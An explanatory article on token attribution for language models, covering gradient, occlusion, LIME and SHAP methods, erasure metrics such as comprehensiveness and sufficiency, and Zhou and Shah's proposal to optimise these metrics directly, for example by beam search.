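# Token attribution by optimising interpretability metrics

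## What token attribution is and how its quality is measured

Token attribution explains a single output of a language model by giving each input token (a word or piece of a word) a score or rank for how much it mattered to that output. For example, a sentiment classifier, which labels reviews as positive or negative, might label "slow but utterly charming" as positive with a confidence of 0.90. One attribution ranks the words *charming*, *utterly*, *but*, *slow*, from most to least important. Another could put *slow* first. Reading the review isn't enough to determine which ranking better describes the model.

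The input is a sequence $x=(x_1,\dots,x_L)$ of $L$ tokens, $f(x)$ is the number to explain, and the attribution is a vector $e=(e_1,\dots,e_L)$ with one entry per token. For a classifier, $f(x)$ is usually the probability of the label it chose. For a model that writes text, it can be the log-probability of a token in the response, as in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026).

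*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a classifier whose attribution scores revealed a flaw that its accuracy did not. The classifier sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and was right on 94% of held-out posts. But the attribution for one post put weight on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

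### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two things people may mean when they call an explanation good: faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process, and plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a predicted risk of reoffending together with its supposed reasons, and takes those reasons to be the model's own. In that situation, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

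Checking whether users work better with the explanations doesn't help either, because users can benefit from explanations that have nothing to do with how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it because the nicer-looking highlights go with the correct answers.

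Measurements show the same gap. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) assembled seven text datasets in which people had marked the passages that support the right answer. One explanation it tested was the model's attention weights, the internal numbers that set how strongly each token contributes to the model's summary of the text. On movie reviews, attention weights agreed with the human markings better than LIME (described below) did, scoring 0.417 against 0.280 on a measure of overlap. But removing words in the order LIME ranked them cut the model's confidence by 0.187 on average, against 0.129 for the order by attention. On two of the other datasets, LIME did better on both measures.

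Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. An explanation approximates the model, so the two will always diverge on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want to measure faithfulness on a scale instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict.

### Five computed attributions

Most methods compute their scores by a fixed rule, and each rule implies a different definition of token importance. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, use five of these methods as baselines.

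The gradient method measures how fast the output changes when the input changes very slightly. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applied it to image classifiers. The paper approximated the network near one image by a linear function and used the size of each pixel's coefficient as the measure of its importance, which takes a single backward pass through the network. For text, the derivative is taken with respect to the token's embedding, the vector of numbers that represents the token inside the model. The token's score is the length of that derivative.

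A gradient can be zero where the input plainly matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example: a function climbs from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and stays flat after that, so at $x=2$ the slope is zero although the variable accounts for the whole output. Their integrated gradients add up the slopes along a straight line from a neutral baseline $x'$ (for text, typically the zero embedding) to the real input:

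$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The scores then sum exactly to $f(x)-f(x')$.

Occlusion removes one piece of the input at a time and scores it by the change in the output. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) did this by covering parts of images. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, removed words and found that a score can be negative, meaning that the model does better without the word. One of their models classified the review "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams" more accurately without "revelatory".

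LIME (Ribeiro et al.) makes many copies of the text with random words missing and runs the model on each. It then fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies close to the original, and uses the coefficients as the attribution. At most $K$ words receive a coefficient.

SHAP comes from cooperative game theory. Imagine adding the words to an empty input one by one and noting how much each changes the output. That depends on the order, so Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, take the average over all orders, known as the Shapley value:

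$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl(f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr)$$

Here $F$ is the set of all tokens and $f(S)$ is the output when only the tokens in $S$ are present. The number of subsets doubles with every extra token, so in practice people estimate the Shapley values by sampling token orders or using Kernel SHAP. Kernel SHAP is a regression like LIME's, with weights that Lundberg and Lee chose so that its solution is the Shapley values.

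Newer methods for large language models extend these rules. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) computes gradients for the model's whole distribution over next words as well as for a single word. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution* (HETA; Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) adds a measure of curvature, because the gradient can be zero even when a larger change to the token would change the output.

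### Why there is no answer key

Different attribution rules often give conflicting scores for the same model and sentence. For a model trained on natural data, there are no known correct scores to check them against. The training labels specify what the model should conclude but not how it gets there, which, as Zhou and Shah point out, is what the explanation was meant to reveal.

Human annotations can't replace the missing answer key. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) considers a classifier that labels a photograph "car" partly because it shows a road. An explanation that correctly points to the road would lose marks if it were scored against a box drawn around the car. The same argument applies to "Posting" in the newsgroup classifier, a word no annotator would have marked. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people understood the model well enough to grade its explanations, they wouldn't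 need any. Researchers can plant a known clue in the data and retrain the model, but that gives them an answer key only for the kinds of reasoning they know how to plant.

So researchers use proxies, which rest on different assumptions, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes. The dominant proxy is erasure: if a token is important to the model, removing it should change the output a lot. For example, if a prediction of "positive" depended mostly on the word *charming*, the model's confidence in that prediction should drop when the word is removed.

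Erasure assumes that each token contributes separately, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg identify in the literature but do not endorse. Zhou and Shah give the example of the review "This movie is great, superb and beautiful", where deleting any one adjective leaves two others to support the same label, so a test that removes single words would find none of them important. Removing several words at once deals with that case. Sundararajan and colleagues raise a harder objection. When the output drops, the attribution may have found the right features, or the altered input may look like nothing the network has seen. They could not devise an empirical test that distinguished a bad attribution from a badly behaved model or an artefact of the altered data, so they turned to axioms instead. Most of the field continued to use erasure. Liu and colleagues and Pramanik and colleagues both judge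 their 2026 methods by perturbing tokens and observing how the output changes.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung and colleagues built on earlier work to define the two most widely used erasure metrics. Let $r$ be the tokens an explanation selects, and $x\setminus r$ the input without them.

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x)-f(x\setminus r) \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x)-f(r)$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's confidence when the selected tokens are removed, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop when only the selected tokens are kept, so lower is better, even though the name suggests the opposite.

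A ranking doesn't say where the selection stops. Zhou and Shah avoid the choice by averaging over every stopping point. Write $\tilde{x}^{(l)}$ for the input without its $l$ top-ranked tokens and $\hat{x}^{(l)}$ for those $l$ tokens alone:

$$\kappa = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L}\bigl(f(x)-f(\tilde{x}^{(l)})\bigr) \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L}\bigl(f(x)-f(\hat{x}^{(l)})\bigr)$$

Here $\kappa$ is comprehensiveness and $\sigma$ is sufficiency. Suppose the tokens of "slow but utterly charming" are ranked *charming*, *utterly*, *but*, *slow*, and the classifier's confidence in "positive" is as follows.

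| Top-ranked words ($l$) | Confidence without them | Confidence with only them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The drops in the middle column are 0, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.40, so $\kappa$ is 0.50. The gaps in the last column are 0.40, −0.05, −0.07, −0.04 and 0, so $\sigma$ is about 0.05. The negative gaps mean that the model's confidence is higher on the fragment than on the full sentence. Reversing the ranking swaps the two results, because removing the bottom words of one order is the same as keeping the top words of the other. Comprehensiveness falls to 0.05 and sufficiency rises to 0.50, both of which are far worse.

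The alternative is to average over a few fixed budgets. A budget is the number or share of tokens that an explanation may select. With $r_s$ for the selection at share $s$ and $B$ for the list of shares,

$$\kappa_B = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{s\in B}\bigl(f(x)-f(x\setminus r_s)\bigr) \qquad \sigma_B = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{s\in B}\bigl(f(x)-f(r_s)\bigr)$$

DeYoung and colleagues used the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) scores LIME and Kernel SHAP at 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%. Fixed budgets suit long documents, where the question is usually whether a short selection is enough, but scores computed with different lists of budgets can't be compared.

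Papers on images more often report deletion and insertion scores, which Petsiuk and colleagues proposed. The deletion score is the area under the curve of the model's confidence as pixels are removed in order of importance. A good explanation makes it small, because confidence drops early. The insertion score is the area under the curve as pixels are restored in the same order, and a good explanation makes it large. Both scores can be applied directly to tokens. If $D$ and $I$ are the average confidence along the removal and insertion steps, and the same removal rule is used throughout, then $\kappa = f(x)-D$ and $\sigma = f(x)-I$. In the example, $D$ is 0.40 and $I$ is about 0.85. Since $f(x)$ is fixed for a given input, raising comprehensiveness is equivalent to lowering the deletion score.

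| Score | What it measures | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Fall in confidence without the top tokens | Higher |
| Sufficiency | Gap to full confidence with only the top tokens | Lower |
| Deletion | Area under the curve as parts go | Lower |
| Insertion | Area under the curve as parts return | Higher |

These directions are conventions that vary between papers. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, subtract the gap from one, so that higher sufficiency is better. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026), both quantities measure how much of the original output remains, so a good explanation has high sufficiency and low comprehensiveness.

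Raw metric values are also hard to compare between models. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) showed with toy models that the highest and lowest values any token ranking can reach depend on the model's inner workings, so a comprehensiveness of 0.5 may be excellent for one classifier and mediocre for another. The metrics can conflict even on a single model. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) treats sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity (how badly the attribution scores predict changes in the output) as three operational definitions of faithfulness that can rank the same two explanations differently.

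### Masks and replacement functions

An explanation can also be a bare selection with no ranking behind it. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, write it as a mask, a vector with one entry per token in which 1 means keep and 0 means remove. Some methods allow values in between, for a token that partly stays. The budget becomes a limit on the number of ones, and sufficiency becomes

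$$f(x)-f(\text{Replace}(x,e)) \quad \text{with} \quad e\in\{0,1\}^L,\ \ \sum_i e_i \le \lceil sL\rceil$$

Comprehensiveness uses the same formula, except that the zeros are now on the important tokens and most of the input stays. Hase and colleagues use a separate mask for each budget, which is more flexible than a ranking because the best pair of words may not include the best single word.

*Replace* is the rule for what stands in for a removed token. Zhou and Shah use the simplest rule, which deletes the word and closes the gap. Other rules substitute a mask token or a zero vector, or leave the text unchanged and block the model's attention to that position. Another option is to average the model's output over plausible replacement words. The same ranking can score differently under each rule because the model receives a different input. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*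 (2026) includes this dependence in its definition of faithfulness. Under that definition, an attribution is faithful only relative to a stated family of interventions and a tolerance, and the model must have been trained on inputs altered by those interventions.

None of these formulas use the size of the scores. Zhao and Aletras criticise the standard metrics for giving the same mark to two attributions that select the same two words, even if one rates the first word far above the second. Their own version randomly blanks out part of each token's vector, in proportion to the token's score. The standard metrics, though, take only an order or a set of tokens and return a number. Four words have 24 possible orders, so a short program could evaluate all of them and keep the best.

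Researchers usually devise a rule for importance, compute the scores, and only then measure how well the scores do on the metric. Zhou and Shah ask why, if the metric measures the quality of an explanation, we shouldn't search for the explanation that maximises it.

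## Treating a metric as the definition of importance

Computing a metric such as comprehensiveness takes the input $x$, the explanation $e$ and the model $f$, and whoever produces the explanation has all three. That is the observation behind Zhou and Shah's question. Take any metric $m$, with its sign set so that higher is better. They say that an explanation $e^*$ *solves* the metric if no other explanation of the same input scores higher:

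$$m(x,e^*)\ \ge\ m(x,e)\quad\text{for all } e\in\mathbb{R}^L$$

An explanation method can optimise erasure metrics directly because it has all the information needed to compute them. A classifier can't optimise its accuracy this way, because accuracy depends on correct labels that it isn't given. Tests that use a known clue planted in the data are similar, because the explanation method isn't given the clue's location.

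Zhou and Shah consider two reasons for not optimising a metric directly. The search might be too hard, or the metric might stop measuring quality once someone optimises it, which is Goodhart's law. Both concerns need to be tested by experiment, but the solution itself follows from the metric's definition and can be worked out from small cases.

### How many scores there are to search

A metric is *value-agnostic* if any two attributions that put the tokens in the same order get the same score. There are infinitely many attribution vectors $e$, but $L$ tokens have only $L!$ orders, so a value-agnostic metric takes at most $L!$ distinct values on one input. Trying every order is therefore guaranteed to find an attribution with the best possible score. This is practical for a four-word review, but a nineteen-word sentence, the average length in the movie reviews Zhou and Shah used, has about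 $1.2\times10^{17}$ orders, which is too many to try.

*Stability Bands for Feature Attribution* (2026) shows that such a metric can fail to distinguish between different attributions. On a price model built on tabular data, three attribution methods ranked the features identically, and all three got a deletion score of 0.980. However, the methods differed in how much they concentrated attribution on a few features, with Gini coefficients (0 for an even spread, near 1 for full concentration) between 0.531 and 0.616.

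A metric is *additive* if it is a sum of terms and each term depends only on the top $l$ tokens:

$$m(x,e)=\sum_{l=0}^{L}h\bigl(x,e^{(l)}\bigr)$$

Here $e^{(l)}$ shows the $l$ highest entries of $e$ and hides the rest. For comprehensiveness, $h$ is the drop in confidence after removing those $l$ tokens, divided by $L+1$. Fixing the top two tokens determines the terms up to $l=2$, whatever order the others take. Beam search can therefore work by extending a few promising partial rankings at a time. Comprehensiveness $\kappa$, sufficiency $\sigma$ and their difference $\Delta=\kappa-\sigma$ are all value-agnostic and additive. Zhou and Shah use $\Delta$ as their target because a search needs a single number.

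### Three words, six orders

Suppose a sentiment classifier is given "great superb film" and has the following confidence in "positive" for each subset of the words. The numbers are made up.

| Words present | Confidence |
|---|---|
| great superb film | 0.95 |
| superb film | 0.90 |
| great film | 0.92 |
| great superb | 0.85 |
| great | 0.88 |
| superb | 0.86 |
| film | 0.50 |
| (none) | 0.50 |

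Removing one word at a time lowers the confidence by 0.05 for *great*, 0.03 for *superb* and 0.10 for *film*, so occlusion ranks *film* first. Yet the confidence for *film* alone is 0.50, no higher than for an empty input. The adjectives score low because either one can keep the confidence high without the other. With *great* removed, *superb* keeps it at 0.90, and it falls to 0.50 only when both are removed.

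Comprehensiveness includes the step at which both are gone. For the order *great*, *superb*, *film*,

$$\kappa=\frac{0+(0.95-0.90)+(0.95-0.50)+(0.95-0.50)}{4}=0.2375$$

The same calculation applies to the other five orders. The drop after removing all three words is always 0.45, so the orders can differ only in the drops after the first and second removals.

| Order | Drop after one word | Drop after two | $\kappa$ (higher is better) | $\sigma$ (lower is better) | $\Delta$ (higher is better) |
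|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| great, superb, film | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.2375 | 0.1550 | 0.0825 |
| superb, great, film | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.2325 | 0.1600 | 0.0725 |
| film, great, superb | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.1600 | 0.2325 | −0.0725 |
| film, superb, great | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.1550 | 0.2375 | −0.0825 |
| great, film, superb | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.1475 | 0.1375 | 0.0100 |
| superb, film, great | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.1375 | 0.1475 | −0.0100 |

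Occlusion's order scores 0.160, about two thirds of the best score, and the best order puts *film* last. The best order for sufficiency is instead *great*, *film*, *superb*, because "great film" preserves more confidence than "great superb".

Zhou and Shah prove that occlusion achieves the best possible score on two other published metrics. One is the rank correlation between the attribution scores and the drops in confidence when each token is removed on its own. Occlusion's scores are those drops, so its correlation is 1, the maximum. The ranking that maximises comprehensiveness (*great*, *superb*, *film*) has a correlation of −0.5.

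The other metric is whether removing the top-ranked token changes the model's decision. With two labels, if removing any single token changes the decision, then removing the one that most reduces confidence in the original label will too. This doesn't always hold with more labels. If the labels start at 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, a removal that yields 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 doesn't change the decision, but one that yields 0.38, 0.42 and 0.20 does, despite a smaller drop in the first label. On Zhou and Shah's two-label movie reviews, removing occlusion's top word flipped 26.4% of decisions, and by the theorem no explanation can flip more.

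A reader who accepts rank correlation as the measure of quality has to accept *film* as the most important word. Most people would find this absurd and reject the metric, but they would then be arguing about what importance means.

### Definitions as evaluations

Zhou and Shah generalise the point into what they call a definition-evaluation duality. Every metric yields a definition of importance, namely the explanation that solves it. In the other direction, every definition $d$ yields a metric:

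$$m(x,e)=-\lVert e-d(x)\rVert$$

If LIME replaces $d$, LIME gets a perfect score of zero. No journal would accept that as evidence for LIME, and Zhou and Shah acknowledge that it looks like circular logic. But grading explanations by comprehensiveness has the same form, because it defines the best explanation as the one that solves comprehensiveness.

Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, had already raised this as an objection. An erasure metric that deletes a single token performs the same calculation as occlusion. They argue that using it to grade another method measures how similar that method is to occlusion and does not measure faithfulness. They tested this on a sentiment classifier with three methods that treat missing words differently: occlusion deletes the word, Marg averages over likely substitutes, and HEDGE scores a span of text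 by replacing everything else with padding tokens. They then varied what the metric did to the words.

| What the metric does (higher is better) | Occlusion | Marg | HEDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes important words | 0.541 | 0.477 | 0.466 |
| Replaces important words with likely ones | 0.378 | 0.391 | 0.324 |
| Pads unimportant words | 0.935 | 0.928 | 0.978 |

Each method scores best on the metric that most resembles it. Ju and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop comparing attribution methods quantitatively in this way.

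Zhou and Shah agree that a metric favours the method that resembles it, but they draw the opposite lesson. They propose taking the method that matches the metric exactly and checking whether its explanations are any good. In response to the charge of circularity, they argue that researchers should study concepts such as comprehensiveness or LIME for their own properties, whether they are usually used as metrics or as explanation methods. They also argue that researchers should judge explanations by "demonstrable utility", a measurable benefit in a task such as finding a spurious correlation, auditing a model for fairness or helping a person decide.

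This answers part of the charge. Optimising a metric is no more circular than grading with it, and it makes the commitment to treating that metric as the definition of importance visible. But the answer gives no reason to prefer comprehensiveness to anything else. Zhou and Shah justify that choice by how widely the field has adopted it. This is weak support because, as Ju and colleagues note, new papers have to report the popular metrics to be comparable with old ones. A bad metric could therefore stay popular for years. The appeal to utility is stronger in principle, though Zhou and Shah cite studies that cast doubt on whether explanations help with any of the tasks they list.

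*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* bases the choice of criterion on how people will use the explanation. Its example, from tabular data, is the notice that a US lender must send when it refuses credit, which has to state the principal reasons. One proposed procedure names the factors with the largest Shapley values. Suppose a short credit history and high utilisation raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only in combination, while past delinquency adds 3 and recent inquiries add 2.5 on their own. The first two factors get Shapley values of 2 each, so a notice with room for two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries, even though correcting either of the first two would have helped the applicant more. Whether the procedure is right depends on the purpose of the notice, which the word "faithful" doesn't specify. The procedure is right if the notice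 is meant to share out responsibility for the score, but it omits the most useful factors if the notice is meant to help people fix errors in their records.

### A set, an order or a vector of scores

The target metric also determines what kind of object the search returns. A set identifies which tokens matter without ranking them. In the three-word example, the best set of one word for comprehensiveness is *film*, with a drop of 0.10, and the best set of two is *great* and *superb*, with a drop of 0.45. Separate masks for each budget can represent both results, but a single ranking can't, because its top two words must include its top word.

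An ordering of tokens is a compromise across subsets of all sizes. It also doesn't show how much more important one token is than the next, though a display can easily suggest that it does. Zhou and Shah's software, run on the review "A triumph , relentless and beautiful in its downbeat darkness .", returns 9.5 for *beautiful*, 8.5 for *triumph*, 7.5 for *its*, 6.5 for *downbeat* and so on down to −0.5 for *darkness*. These scores are the ranks 11 to 1 with 1.5 subtracted from each, so neighbouring scores always differ by exactly one, however much the model's reliance on the two tokens differs. The subtraction makes the signs agree as far as possible with occlusion, so that words that count against the prediction get negative scores.

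Zhou and Shah list the missing distances as a limitation but argue that it matters little at present, because popular tools show only the top few words, few studies have examined whether people benefit from the exact values, and the popular metrics don't use them. The last reason depends on the choice of metric, since an older metric is based entirely on the values.

### Infidelity, an objective with a formula

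Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, treat an attribution $\phi$ as a prediction of what happens when the input changes. Draw a perturbation $I$ from a chosen distribution and subtract it from the input. The scores predict a change of $I^\top\phi$. *Infidelity* is the average squared error of that prediction, so lower is better:

$$\text{INFD}(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_I\Bigl[\bigl(I^\top\phi-(f(x)-f(x-I))\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

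For word removal, $I$ has a 1 for each removed word and a 0 elsewhere, and the predicted drop is the sum of the removed words' scores. Since the expression is quadratic in $\phi$, setting its derivative to zero gives the optimum directly:

$$\phi^*=\bigl(\mathbb{E}[II^\top]\bigr)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[I\,(f(x)-f(x-I))\bigr]$$

This is least-squares regression. It requires no search, only enough model runs to estimate two averages. The matrix $\mathbb{E}[II^\top]$ must be invertible, so the perturbations must vary enough to separate the effects of different tokens.

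The optimum depends entirely on the distribution of $I$, and Yeh and colleagues show that several familiar methods are special cases.

| Perturbation | Explanation with the least infidelity |
|---|---|
| A tiny change to one feature | The gradient |
| Removing one feature | Occlusion |
| Removing sets of features, with Kernel SHAP's weights | The Shapley values |
| One fixed move to a baseline | Any scores that sum to the total change, integrated gradients included |

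Some of these hold only up to a scaling of each score by the feature's value. They are strong evidence for the duality, and they predate its name by several years. Occlusion and SHAP are both optimised attributions with the same objective, but they differ in which perturbations they include.

The three-word example shows how much that choice matters. If $I$ always removes one word, the optimum is 0.05, 0.03 and 0.10 for *great*, *superb* and *film*, the same as occlusion. If $I$ always removes two words, the scores have to satisfy three equations:

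$$\phi_A+\phi_B=0.45,\qquad \phi_A+\phi_C=0.09,\qquad \phi_B+\phi_C=0.07$$

Here $A$, $B$ and $C$ are *great*, *superb* and *film*, and their attributions are 0.235, 0.215 and −0.145. *Film* has moved from the highest attribution to the lowest and now counts against the prediction. Both sets of attributions have an infidelity of exactly zero on their own perturbations. The Shapley values, which average over sets of all sizes, are about 0.212, 0.192 and 0.047.

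*DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) writes ten metrics in a common form, four that grade scores and six that grade orders. It proves that a single attribution is optimal on all ten if one set of scores tracks the effects of removal as well as possible for every collection of subsets. "Great superb film" violates this condition. Single removals require *film* to score above *superb* (0.10 against 0.03), but removing each of them together with *great* requires the reverse (0.09 against 0.45). Any model for which words are redundant in this way will break the condition, and redundancy is common in text. *DeepFaith* treats the common optimum as a stand-in for ground truth and trains a neural network to approximate it, but no common optimum exists where the condition fails.

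Redundancy isn't the only source of conflict between metrics, which can also occur in a model where adding a feature never lowers the score. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* gives an example of such a model with four features and a full score of 20. Removing the two features picked out by the attribution with zero infidelity lowers the score by 14 points, while removing the two picked out by another attribution, with an infidelity of 28, lowers it by 19.

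### Three ways to keep an explanation short

People usually want short explanations, but the standard metrics do little to ensure them. *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* (Singh, Barsky and colleagues, 2026) compares two masks for the same picture of a digit, one marking about 25% of the image as important and the other about 89%.

| Share of image marked | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
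|---|---|---|
| 24.7% | 0.981 | 0.118 |
| 88.7% | 0.986 | 0.118 |

The oversized mask scores slightly better. This is one pair of masks, chosen to make the point, but the reason applies to other masks too. Insertion and deletion add or remove pixels in ranked order, and where the highlighted region ends doesn't change that order. Comprehensiveness averaged over every stopping point has the same limitation for tokens.

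One remedy is to fix the budget and look for the best set of that size. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, did this for images, with masks that kept between 5% and 80% of the picture. They then looked for the smallest area $a$ at which the preserved part still reached a chosen output level $\Phi_0$:

$$a^*=\min\{a:\ f(m_a\otimes x)\ge \Phi_0\}$$

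Here $m_a$ is the best mask of area $a$, and $m_a\otimes x$ is the image with everything outside the mask blurred. If the search has found the best mask at each size, the result also implies that no smaller mask is enough.

Another is a penalty, which charges a price $\lambda$ for each token selected. For a set $z$ of tokens to remove, the objective becomes

$$\max_z\ \bigl(f(x)-f(x\setminus z)\bigr)-\lambda|z|$$

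An earlier method by Fong and Vedaldi took this form, with a further penalty for ragged masks. Fong and colleagues dropped it because confidence, area and smoothness have no common unit. Different values of $\lambda$ give different masks, and there is no clear way to tell which is right. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, also credits the fixed area with removing the dependence on $\lambda$. *Right Labels, Wrong Reasons* (2026) found a similar problem in simple models fitted to imitate classifiers that assign several labels at once. When few features were allowed, a penalised version either picked the most predictive feature or performed at close to chance level, depending on the penalty's strength.

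The third approach is to treat brevity as a separate objective and keep every explanation that no other beats on both brevity and the metric. This set is the *Pareto front*. The three approaches give different answers even for a three-word input.

| Demand | Selected words |
|---|---|
| Budget of one | film |
| Budget of two | great, superb |
| Penalty below 0.225 per word | great, superb |
| Penalty above 0.225 per word | none |
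| Separate objective | none; film; great and superb |

No penalty selects *film* alone, because any penalty low enough to make *film* worth including gives the pair a higher score. A budget can select *film*, but only if it is set to exactly one word. The Pareto front contains all the candidates and leaves the choice to the reader, which is more informative but less convenient.

In practice the approaches overlap. *Extremal Contours* (2025), another image method, uses either an adaptive penalty or a target area, and varying the target shows the trade-off between size and faithfulness. Singh and colleagues start with an accuracy-based measure of how well the mask separates useful pixels from useless ones, then subtract the marked share of the image. This distinguishes the small mask, which scores 0.617, from the large one, which scores −0.019. But the subtraction is still a penalty with its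 weight set at one, so one percentage point of area counts as much as one point of the accuracy-based measure. They also recommend choosing the threshold for "marked" that maximises the final score, which leaves part of the metric open to tuning.

*Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) named high faithfulness, low complexity and low sensitivity as properties worth optimising. Sensitivity is how much the explanation changes when the input changes slightly. The paper optimised these properties separately and left joint optimisation to future work. Some of them are inadequate as the only objective. Yeh and colleagues point out that an explanation that gives the same scores for every input has the lowest sensitivity, even though it explains nothing.

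Zhang, Santacruz and colleagues (2025), in *EVO-LRP*, optimised a similar trio, and moved the search to a different place. They didn't search for the scores of each image. They tuned the rule that computes them. The rule, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts with the model's output and passes it back through the network, and each neuron $k$ divides its relevance $R_k$ among the neurons $j$ that feed it:

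$$R_j=\sum_k\left(\alpha\,\frac{a_jw_{jk}^+}{\sum_{j'}a_{j'}w_{j'k}^+}-\beta\,\frac{a_jw_{jk}^-}{\sum_{j'}a_{j'}w_{j'k}^-}\right)R_k$$

Here $a_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$, and $w^+$ and $w^-$ are the positive and negative connection weights. Since $\alpha-\beta$ must equal 1, each layer has one free parameter. An evolutionary algorithm proposed 100 settings at a time, scored them on 64 photographs and moved towards the better ones for up to 300 rounds. The tuned rule applies to every image, so it can overfit a single image far less than a search over that image's attribution scores can.

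| Method | Faithfulness (higher is better) | Sparseness (higher is better) | Sensitivity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest propagation rule, untuned | 0.086 | 0.492 | 1.16 |
| LIME | 2.24 | 0.481 | 0.616 |
| $\alpha\beta$ rule, tuned | 1.46 | 0.670 | 0.273 |

Tuning for faithfulness or low sensitivity produced explanations that covered broad regions, while tuning for sparseness produced the outlines of objects. When Zhang and colleagues tuned for two metrics at once, the values were almost the same as when they tuned for each alone (for example, joint tuning gave 1.44 for faithfulness and 0.672 for sparseness), so there is little trade-off between the goals within this family of rules.

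The size of the improvement is harder to judge. The paper defines faithfulness as the absolute value of a correlation, which can't exceed 1, but reports values of 1.46 and 2.24. LIME has the higher average, though it varies widely between images. The comparison doesn't include an untuned $\alpha\beta$ rule, so the gain could come more from the rule than from the tuning. The other rule that Zhang and colleagues tuned supports this possibility, since its faithfulness was 0.058, below the 0.086 of the simplest rule with no tuning. All of these results come from one image classifier, but the approach would apply to any text attribution rule with adjustable settings.

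## Searching over sets and orderings of tokens

Zhou and Shah's first concern was that the search might be too hard. An ordinary review has too many possible rankings to try them all, and scoring each one takes dozens of model runs. A search is practical only if it finds a good ranking after trying a tiny fraction of them.

### Beam search

Beam search builds a ranking from the most important word down and keeps a short list of partial rankings. The width $B$ is the length of this list.

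1. Start with an empty ranking.
2. Extend every ranking on the list with each word that it doesn't yet include.
3. Add up the terms of the metric that each extended ranking already determines, and keep the $B$ rankings with the highest totals.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the rankings include every word, then return the best one.

Step 3 needs an additive metric. The totals are comparable because all the rankings on the list have the same length.

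The table shows the steps of the search on "great superb film" with comprehensiveness as the target. The numbers in brackets are running totals of the drops in confidence.

| Words ranked | Width 1 keeps | Width 2 keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | film (0.10) | film (0.10); great (0.05) |
| 2 | film, great (0.19) | great, superb (0.50); film, great (0.19) |
| 3 | film, great, superb (0.64) | great, superb, film (0.95); film, great, superb (0.64) |

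Dividing by four gives a comprehensiveness of 0.160 at width 1 and 0.2375 at width 2, which is the best any order can reach. At width 1, the search removes *film* first because that causes the largest single drop, and it can't undo that choice. At width 2, it keeps *great* as a candidate for one more step and finds that removing both adjectives lowers the confidence by 0.45.

Even at width 1, the search avoids this trap when it optimises Zhou and Shah's own target, comprehensiveness minus sufficiency. Ranking *film* first gains 0.10 for the drop but loses 0.45 because *film* alone preserves none of the model's confidence. Ranking *great* first gains 0.05 and loses only 0.07. The search therefore starts with *great*, adds *superb*, and reaches the optimum. This may partly explain why narrow beams also do well on real reviews.

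For short texts, the search could be guaranteed to find the best ranking. Each term of the metric depends on which words are in the top $l$ but not on their order, so the model only has to process subsets of the review's words. A nineteen-word review has 524,288 subsets. A program could run the model on all of them and record the best order leading to each. This is feasible for one short review, but a review twice as long has about $2.7\times10^{11}$ subsets.

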